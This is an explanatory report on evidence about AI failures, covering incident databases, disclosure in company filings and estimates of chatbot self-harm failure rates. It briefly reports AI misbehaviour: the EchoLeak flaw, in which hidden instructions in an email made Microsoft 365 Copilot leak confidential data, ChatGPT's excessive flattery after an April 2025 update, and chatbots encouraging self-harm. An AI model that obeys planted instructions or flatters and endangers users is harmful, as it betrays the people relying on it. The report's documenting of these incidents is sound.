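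Wiblin (2026) points out that 80% of the organisations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they can't have had a failed pilot. Of the 20% that did run one, a quarter succeeded (5 divided by 20). This reading of the table is better, but it still doesn't give the success rate of pilots, because the table counts organisations. A company with nine abandoned pilots and one success would presumably count as successful.

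The sample is also small. Wiblin notes that if the percentages come from the 52 interviews, 5% is two or three companies. About ten companies would have run pilots, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Challapally and colleagues call the figures only "directionally accurate" and warn that sample sizes and definitions of success vary. Estrada's article put the number of interviews at 150, nearly three times the report's 52.

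Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, found no support for the "zero return" claim. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he points out that a project can fall short of a marked and sustained effect and still bring some return. The interview questions included one about return on investment, but the report doesn't give the answers. Werbach called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. The newsletter Exponential View later tried to trace the 95% figure and contacted MIT and the report's authors. Its verdict, as extracted in beSpacific's *How “95%” escaped into the world and why so many believed it*, was "methodologically weak".

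The report also contradicts itself. Challapally and colleagues write that about 67% of tools built with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools built in-house. Any mix of the two would have a deployment rate of at least 33%, which is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate unless most deployed tools then disappointed. A table in the same section presents nearly identical numbers as shares of all deployments, which is a different quantity.

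Critics suspected a commercial motive too. Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on AI tools that don't learn or remember, and recommend agent technology as the remedy. Wiblin notes that all four of them work on such technology. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

The critics are right that nobody should cite the 95% figure as the failure rate of AI pilots. The figure is also out of date because, as Wiblin notes, the projects ran on models from 2024, which were far weaker than today's. But rejecting the figure doesn't show that most pilots succeed, as Werbach added.

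Raynovich was less careful in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*. Raynovich's research firm, Futuriom, had a database of more than 130 case studies in which companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Nestlé, reported gains from AI. Raynovich admitted that the database was biased toward successes, but still argued that it was "just not possible" for 95% of companies to be failing when some of the world's largest were succeeding.

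Many AI projects can succeed even if 95% of companies that try AI fail. If 2,600 companies tried it and 95% failed, 130 would still succeed, and a researcher looking for successes could find every one. The size of the successful companies doesn't change this. To refute the 95% claim, Futuriom would have needed a list of companies that had started AI projects, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes.

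## Which failures reach an incident database?

An AI failure enters an incident database only if somebody notices it, blames an AI system and tells someone else. Mengesha and colleagues describe this process as six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. A failure stopped by any of them leaves no entry, however serious the harm was.

### From harm to entry

Two examples lie near opposite extremes of how likely a failure is to reach an incident database. In one, an American chatbot gives a user a shocking reply, which spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes.

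Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can report it. A chatbot's user sees a faulty reply immediately, but a rejected borrower sees only a refusal and has no way of knowing that someone with the same income two streets away got the loan. Seeing the pattern requires data on thousands of applicants, which usually only the lender has.

Next, somebody has to attribute the harm to AI. That is easy with a chatbot, since nothing else could have written the reply. But a borrower refused a loan by an AI system may blame their own debts or an unfriendly bank clerk.

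A record of the failure must then exist and survive. The chatbot's user takes a screenshot. The lender may have stored its decisions but deleted the old scores or replaced the model without keeping a copy.

Disclosure means that the record reaches someone who will report it. The user posts the screenshot, and journalists report the failure. An analyst at the lender who finds the postcode pattern first has to get managers and lawyers to agree to disclose it. In Mengesha and colleagues' version of the story, no resident can afford to sue and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies what the old one did.

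The last two filters belong to the database. Its contributors or software must find the report, and they are more likely to find an English-language story about a famous chatbot than an article in a regional newspaper in another language. The report must also fall within the database's scope. The postcode model clearly harms people, but an editor might have to decide whether a simple scoring formula counts as AI.

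Many harms fall between these extremes. Mengesha and colleagues rate three kinds of incident as moderately likely to be included: biased algorithms that end up in court, incidents that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security. People have detected and recorded these harms, but the cases can still go unattributed or undisclosed.

### How the losses multiply

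The pass rates in the following table are invented. Each is the share of events reaching a filter that get through it, so multiplying all six gives the inclusion probability.

| Filter | Chatbot reply: pass rate | Left of 10,000 | Postcode model: pass rate | Left of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 9,500 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Attribution | 95% | 9,025 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Recording | 95% | 8,574 | 50% | 500 |
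| Disclosure | 90% | 7,716 | 10% | 50 |
| Capture | 90% | 6,945 | 50% | 25 |
| Scope | 95% | 6,598 | 80% | 20 |

The chatbot reply has a 66% chance of becoming an entry, 330 times the postcode model's 0.2%, although their pass rates differ by at most a factor of nine at any single filter. If a database held ten entries of each kind, there would be about 15 such chatbot replies and about 5,000 discriminatory credit models in the world.

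The example also shows how little a database's staff can do. If they captured and accepted every available report, the number of credit-model entries would rise from 20 to 50. If lenders and their employees disclosed half of the recorded cases instead of a tenth, the number would rise to 100 even if the staff changed nothing.

### Who sends in the reports

By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them (84%), an average of 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. Most submissions were news articles, and the rest included academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

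Most contributors told the AIID that they find incidents passively, by reading an article and submitting it. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. The database therefore depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people happen to read. If one of the busiest contributors stopped submitting for three months, new entries could drop even if the number of harms stayed the same.

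The OECD's AIM doesn't depend on volunteers, because software gathers its articles. But a harm still has to become news before the software can find it. Neither AIM's software nor the AIID's volunteers have access to a company's internal log of its chatbot's mistakes.

### When entries and events don't match

A harm that passes every filter may produce more than one entry. AIM groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so related articles that appear further apart may become separate events. For example, if a self-driving car hits a cyclist in March, the cyclist sues in May and a court rules the following year, AIM could list the crash three times, even though its software checks for existing entries.

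Other entries cover many events at once. AIM's models let through what Mengesha and colleagues call "composite narratives", which are general articles about a type of harm. The AIID's editors look for distinct incidents, but sometimes group several under one title when journalists treat them as one story.

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite narratives.

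Of the 12 matching entries in the AIID, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composites. A language model estimated that these 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of that total came from two of the composites, one based on OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting entries would therefore overstate the number of individual cases in AIM many times over, and give an AIID entry about thousands of people the same weight as an entry about one.

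Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some double counting gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many go unreported. This holds for AIM, whose 77 entries greatly overcount the cases that made the news but are far fewer than the 4 million failed conversations that the same researchers estimated for 2025.

Better software would remove many of the duplicates, but some events have no natural boundaries. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody outside the government can say exactly when officials began using the algorithm. The end of the harm is equally hard to date, since some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could reasonably file the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family.

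Widely used products raise a similar problem. If a translation program makes the same sexist error for thousands of users, each case is a separate harm with the same cause. The AIID's editors have proposed treating such cases as "variants" of a known incident. This would keep the list readable, but the number of incidents would be a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

### Harm to workers

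An entry can pass all six filters and still be hard to find. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested this by searching AIM and the AIID in August 2024 for harm to workers, with a focus on the United States.

AIM labels the groups that each incident affects. Ledford found 600 US incidents since January 2023 with the label "workers", but AIM classed 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of all its entries. The 600 is therefore a poor estimate of how many workers were injured or dismissed. The label also covers people who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure from their employers, as well as people whose jobs AI has changed.

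The AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms and read the results. The terms matched 126 incidents, but only 57 were about AI's effects on workers. "Scheduling" matched six incidents, all relevant, but missed the other 51. "Compensation" matched 33, of which 11 were relevant. Many of the others involved money companies had paid to consumers.

Both databases also reflect what the news media choose to cover. In AIM, incidents that affect workers are concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage. Actors have publicists and are often well known, so an incident that affects them is probably much more likely to be recorded than one that affects a warehouse worker whose schedule is set by software.

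Even a well-covered incident can be hard to classify. Amazon built a recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower. Some news articles blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly described the tool as better than human judgment. A database editor who saw only the latter might not recognise the incident as a harm to job applicants.

Both databases have grown a lot since 2024, so Ledford's counts are out of date. The databases still depend on news coverage, and the 57 incidents were never an estimate of how many workers AI had harmed.

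### Why companies stay silent

Companies could fill many of these gaps, because they often know about a failure before anyone else. A simple economic argument suggests that they would. A company with a clean record gains by proving it, so investors become suspicious of companies that disclose nothing. The best of the silent companies then gain by disclosing too, and this repeats until only the worst remain silent.

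In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) list several things that can interrupt this process: the cost of revealing commercially valuable information, fear for the company's reputation, uncertainty, and managers' own incentives. Uncertainty is probably the most important for AI, because the argument works only if investors know that a company has something to reveal. They can't tell a lender that keeps quiet about its postcode model from a lender that doesn't have one.

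Some failures also cost the company very little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of scam advertisements on Facebook that use deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). The victims lose money, but the law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post. Investors in a company as big as Alphabet, Google's parent, may not care about a misleading AI-generated image in the search results.

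A deployer may also leave a failure unreported without meaning to hide it. It may not understand the system it bought, and the provider can change the system without telling customers. If a hospital's AI scribe starts making more errors after an update, the hospital may not know about the update.

Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but often to a regulator rather than the public. Those reports may help the regulator without ever reaching a public database.

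### What companies tell their investors

US securities law is a good test of how much companies disclose. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements, so they have a reason to take disclosure seriously.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM with 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies. Language models assigned one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, to each incident and to each passage about AI in the filings. The models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

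For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made an annual filing beforehand and another regular filing afterwards. The researchers checked whether the incident's risk type appeared in the filings in force at the time, and again in the next one:

| Was the incident's risk type disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
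| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings before and after the event both included that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but neither filing included a matching risk.

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They disclosed it for only 2% of social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

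Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because companies disclose harms that can cost them money. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain, sue or leave, while disinformation harms the public at large and rarely gives anyone a legal claim. This explanation is plausible but fits the Turkish case less well, because the outlets were identifiable businesses that lost readers. The researchers also had no data on what each incident cost, so they couldn't test it directly.

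A company that lists many AI risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Companies had disclosed the right risk type in advance for 62% of system failures, compared with 54% expected by chance, and for 1% of social system harms, compared with 29% expected by chance. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at anticipating system failures. The larger gap was in social system harms, which they anticipated far less often than chance would predict.

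A matching risk type is also a low standard, because a company can meet it by warning about this kind of problem without telling investors that the problem had happened. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Where they had disclosed the risk both before and after an incident, they left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and changed it without adding anything about that type of risk in another 44%.

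The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This helps investors who want to know what could go wrong, but it adds little to incident databases because a longer list of possible harms contains no new events.

Chincholikar and Chawla applied a stricter standard to a smaller sample. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations that the researchers couldn't confidently identify, or no named organisation at all. They then searched each company's SEC filings from the following 12 months for any mention of the incident:

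| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents out of 307 |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. For example, a filing could warn about privacy in general after a chatbot leaked personal data. The language matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

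The seven incidents with a specific disclosure or a legal consequence mostly involved large sums or formal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. How severely people were harmed had no detectable influence, but seven cases are far too few to rule one out.

A keyword search can miss disclosures, so Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents that had no specific disclosure. They found no missed disclosures. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Even then, roughly nine in ten incidents would have no specific disclosure.

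One study finds that companies disclosed about half of the incidents and the other finds about 2%, because the first figure counts any incident for which a company mentioned the general type of risk. The studies' figures for how often a company reported the event itself are close, at 1.7% and 1.3%. The studies aren't fully independent, because both use the AIID and a few companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, dominate both samples.

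None of this shows that the companies broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an entry in the AIID doesn't make an incident material. They also didn't search press releases, company blogs or earnings calls, where a company could have disclosed a failure that it left out of its SEC filings.

Filings also cover only part of the industry. Of Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was outside their sample, although they linked it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

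### What companies know and the public doesn't

Both studies start from incidents that were already public, so they can't count the ones that companies kept to themselves. Evidence about undisclosed incidents is much rougher.

On 26 September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Many of these incidents were not public. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed six safety incidents (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

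It would be a mistake to add these tens of thousands of incidents to the AIID's total, because most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make their models misbehave. Many would fail the scope filter even if the companies published every detail. But the companies had already detected these events, attributed them to AI and recorded them, which outsiders cannot do in the postcode example. For any incidents that did cause harm, the main remaining obstacle to inclusion in the database was therefore disclosure.

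A survey by BSI, the British standards body, suggests that ordinary businesses also have many unreported failures. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the previous year and that only 38% had a programme for governing their use of AI. Jordan Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, dates the survey to October 2026 and adds that fewer than half of the businesses had a formal process for managing incidents. A business without such a process may notice a failure but not record it.

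The 75% figure is not a harm rate, because a manager could reasonably use "AI failure" for a failure to deliver, such as an assistant that staff stopped using, as well as for a harm, such as a chatbot that leaked customers' data. BSI also sells certification and training, so it benefits if businesses worry about AI failures.

*AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey conducted for IBM, which sells software for governing AI. In September 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year.

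That is about 2,600 executives. Some may work for the same company or have the same incident in mind, and a problem can reach a board without harming anyone. But even if only one in ten of their answers referred to a separate incident that the AIID would accept, this sample alone would account for about 260 incidents in a year. The AIID added 148 from all countries between May and July.

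## What do incident records show, and what do their counts leave out?

An incident database can miss most AI failures and still be useful, because one well-documented case proves that a failure can happen. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student, which shows that a false alarm from such a detector can cause harm.

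A good record also shows how a harm unfolded. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the detector's error ordinary. It became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A school can require that confirmation without knowing how often detectors make mistakes.

### Who responds after a harm

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used the AIID to study what people and companies do after an incident. They downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in March 2025, and sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then read all the reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one report as a "response". Editors introduced this tag in 2023 for official statements by a developer or deployer.

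Only five of the 163 reports with the tag were official statements that a company had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was a security company's report on a robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies said they would learn from these incidents but didn't explain what they would do differently. The other tagged reports covered comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from companies, and reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers.

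Having a known company to blame did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from the people affected. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old student lobbied in Washington, and the state committed to drafting new laws.

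Timing may explain part of this pattern. Deepfake incidents became common at about the time editors started tagging responses, so older incidents involving large companies may have been less likely to get a tag. Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more fully when they harm an organisation than when they harm individual users, but they call the evidence, which comes from a handful of cases, tentative.

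Responses look far more common under a broader definition. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gave a language model one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM. They asked it to list every action anyone took after the incident, including lawsuits, apologies, product restrictions and denials. The model found at least one action in 6,902 entries (71%). A second model checked 375 of the listed actions against the articles and judged 87% of them faithful.

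The 71% is based on press reports and includes companies' promises, whether or not they kept them. It excludes repairs that companies made privately. Popchanovska and colleagues didn't remove duplicate incidents across databases, so they studied fewer than 9,705 separate events.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children show

In October 2026, Jiao and colleagues published a study of 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. They took 1,143 from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers labelled the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the one failure that contributed most directly.

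About a third of the incidents (447) involved sexualised images of children or sexual exploitation. Another 409 involved psychological harm, such as compulsive use or self-harm. The main failures fell into four groups:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The AI model's behaviour or reliability | 196 | 15% |
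| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing AI models is not enough to anticipate the harms to children that news reports most often document. Age checks, limits on companion chatbots and rules about depicting real people matter too. Their individual cases support this well. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls they went to school with. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its young users could have protected them by itself.

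The 15% figure is weaker evidence because it depends on how the researchers classified ambiguous incidents. In 2023, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a failure to respect the context rather than a defect in the model, but a model that handled young users better would also have prevented it. The two researchers' agreement on the main failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional.

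The data don't support the phrase "safe by benchmark" in the title, because the researchers did not record any system's score on a safety benchmark. They are more careful about how often harm occurs, and warn that a child gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a journalist can report.

### What the records usually lack

News articles often reveal that an app had no age check, but they rarely explain why an AI system produced a particular output. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would need when the system is an agent, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser:

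- **Activity logs:** the user's instructions, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions.
- **System details:** the exact version of the system, how its developer trained it and what had recently changed.
- **Tool information:** what the agent could access, what it tried to do and which errors it met.

The AIID and AIM don't systematically include any of these. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal the recipient's confidential data, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs.

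Investigators can learn much more when an authority has the power to collect evidence. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Its author was able to identify 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to the company's culture, largely because regulators had published detailed investigations.

Even with complete logs, a developer may not be able to determine what caused an incident. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had full access to the model but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. Logs also contain private conversations, which is a good reason not to publish them in full or keep them forever. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a journalist who heard about a harm two months later might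 find that the best evidence no longer existed.

### How a count can triple while the harm rate falls

Incident databases are much weaker evidence about how common a harm is. The expected number of entries is exposure times harm rate times inclusion probability, so growth in the count combines growth in all three. In the earlier invented example, AI scribes transcribed 10 million appointments and produced five database entries. Suppose that a year later clinics use scribes four times as much, the scribes make half as many harmful errors per appointment, and journalists take more interest:

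| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments (exposure) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harmful errors per appointment (harm rate) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Share of harms that reach the database (inclusion probability) | 0.5% | 0.75% | × 1.5 |
| Database entries | 5 | 15 | × 3 |

The count triples, the number of harms doubles and the risk per appointment halves. A patient deciding whether to allow a scribe needs the risk per appointment, and a health ministry deciding how many complaints staff to hire needs the total number of harms, but neither can work out this figure from the 15 entries.

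Small counts also vary by chance. If a database gains an average of five entries of one kind per year and the harms are independent, it will gain between one and ten in nearly every year. A rise from five to eight might therefore be due to chance.

### The latest trends

The AIID recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022. AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited the 50% annual rise in the AIID's counts from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer.

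Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID's yearly counts keep changing, even for past years. Editors are still adding old cases, such as the Kansas police lieutenant's misuse of a licence-plate reader, so a recent year can look low only because editors have had less time to add its cases.

The AI Index is a yearly reference work for policymakers and researchers, so how it presents incident counts matters. Stanford HAI warns that the AIID is more likely to include incidents that are highly visible or covered by English-language media, and that it may underrepresent less accessible regions. But the chapter's highlights give the rise from 233 to 362 incidents without showing how much AI use grew over the same year. MIT, whose tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents, also warns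 that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that trends are only indicative.

If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025 and the inclusion probability stayed the same, the average harm rate fell. Chatbot use very likely grew that much. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US users of conversational AI rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Nobody can do this calculation properly for AI as a whole, because there is no sensible way to add a mile of driving to a credit decision. A harm rate only makes sense for a specific kind of harm and use.

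### Estimating one rate: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' figures for chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, are an estimate of one such rate for US users.

The researchers first used a language model to find matching entries in the databases. It found two in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. In AIM, matches rose from eight to 77, but most were duplicates or general articles. These counts don't by themselves show that chatbots became several times more dangerous.

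No public source gives the number of relevant conversations, so the researchers built an estimate in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They kept the 18% who live in the United States, then scaled the result up to include other companies' chatbots. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms had fallen from about 75% to 60%.
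3. They multiplied the weekly users by 0.15%. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), this is the share whose conversations in a given week include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
4. They multiplied the resulting conversations by the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. They put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI introduced newer models.

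The results differ sharply from the raw count:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Failed conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failure rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The last figure is the growth in failures divided by the growth in exposure, or 1.67/3. The paper prints this fraction inverted, as 3/1.7, but gives approximately the right answer, 0.55.

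Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of rising exposure and a falling rate "mitigating". If both were rising, they would call it "escalating". To allow for errors in their estimates, they ran a simulation that assumed the true number of failures could be between half and twice their estimate, and exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5. Their final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

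Under the assumptions behind the 58.6% figure, the probability that the rate fell by more than 5% is about 82%. The researchers then deliberately move weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain. This makes the published 58.6% more cautious, so it is not the probability that the rate fell.

The label "mitigating" also sounds reassuring, even though the estimated number of failures rose by 1.6 million that year. The researchers warn that the label does not indicate the scale of a harm. They add that a full analysis should subtract any harm that the AI prevented, but they did not estimate how many people a chatbot helped.

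### How far to trust the result

Both the 0.15% figure and the figure for the quality of the replies come from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in showing improvement. If the true share of users in crisis were 0.3% in both years, the conversations and the failures would both double and the failure rate would stay the same. The estimated fall in the rate therefore depends almost entirely on step 4. The simulation doesn't account for this because it treats errors in the two estimates as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other.

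Step 4 has a serious weakness because OpenAI measured those shares on test conversations it chose for being likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A reply could also fall short of OpenAI's standards without encouraging self-harm. The 60% is therefore probably much too high for ordinary conversations, as are the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million. Even if the true total for 2025 were a hundredth of the larger estimate, it would be 40,000, far more than the databases recorded.

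The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but the reduction was smaller in a separate test. Clinicians judged 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that OpenAI's October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the older model behind the 60% figure. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, clinicians' agreement on what a good reply was ranged from 71% to 77%.

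Another problem is that other companies had about 40% of the traffic by late 2025, and Google, the largest of them, had not published comparable data on its users by May 2026. The following table repeats the calculation for each month under less favourable assumptions, with approximate results.

| Assumption | Failure rate in 2025 | Compared with 60% in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues' own | 33% | × 0.56 |
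| Other companies' chatbots did not improve | 44% | × 0.73 |
| Failures fell by only 52%, starting in October, at every company | 49% | × 0.81 |
| Failures fell by only 52%, starting in October, and only at OpenAI | 53% | × 0.89 |

The rate falls in every row, so a decline is fairly believable if OpenAI's models really did improve. OpenAI's estimate that inadequate replies fell by 65% in real conversations about self-harm and suicide also suggests a decline. But the decline could be anywhere from modest to large, and there would be none if other companies' chatbots had become much worse.

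Yearly totals also don't show when the change happened. In estimates that use the researchers' own inputs, failed conversations rose to roughly 650,000 in July 2025 and then fell to about 130,000 in December. About four fifths of the year's estimated failures came before August. The estimates fell in August and October, when the newer models arrived, and were lower in December than in January, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024.

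An average can also hide the people most at risk. Most of the high-profile suicides in which people blame a chatbot involve teenagers. Many teenagers use character platforms such as Character.AI, whose chatbots tend to validate what users tell them, and improving ChatGPT doesn't help those users. Some of the conversations in these cases also ran to thousands of messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep the company's safeguards reliable in long conversations. A rate that counts every conversation equally gives little weight to a chatbot relationship that becomes dangerous over months.

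### When a recorded count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of harms in a database as a minimum, reasoning that the recorded harms must have happened. Their simulation therefore discards any outcome with fewer harms than the database contains. This made little difference for self-harm, because the recorded number was far below 4 million. It would matter more for a harm that databases cover well.

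A database's count is not a reliable minimum if it counts the same harm repeatedly. AIM's 77 entries for 2025 contained only three individual cases, so 77 would be a valid minimum for such cases only if at least 74 others had gone unrecorded. That is plausible for bad advice given in private, but much less so for fatal crashes, which police and regulators investigate.

It also fails when an entry doesn't describe the right kind of harm. The AIID's 12 entries for 2025 included safety tests, in which testers had provoked the bad replies, and OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. Those users were in distress, but the figures don't show that ChatGPT answered them badly. The language model still used entries like these to estimate at least 10,014 harms, so that number isn't a minimum for failed conversations.

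Disputed causes create the same difficulty. The AIID accepts alleged harms, and plaintiffs in lawsuits over suicides allege that a chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. If a court later found that the chatbot played no part, the database would have counted a harm that AI did not cause. One such entry could greatly distort a count of two or three deaths, though it hardly matters beside thousands of unrecorded failures.

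Records of the same harm can disagree even when the event seems clear. The language model found six AIID entries for 2024 on wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match, and estimated that they represented 15 to 71 harms. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases that year. Mengesha and colleagues had no reliable count of police searches, so they declined to say whether the rate was rising or falling. They also declined to judge the trend in deepfake investment scams and in AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, because nobody knows how many attempts fail.

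## What happens when a deployment appears in both kinds of record?

Some deployments have both a published success story and a documented failure, and comparing the two accounts shows what each leaves out. Four well-known examples are Klarna's customer-service assistant, Epic's sepsis model, Presto's drive-through ordering system and Replit's coding agent. They are unusually well documented, so they can show how such accounts come to disagree, but not how common each kind of disagreement is.

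### Klarna's assistant

On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced results from the first month of an AI assistant built with OpenAI. *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* (Briggs, 2024) reproduces the announcement. Klarna said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

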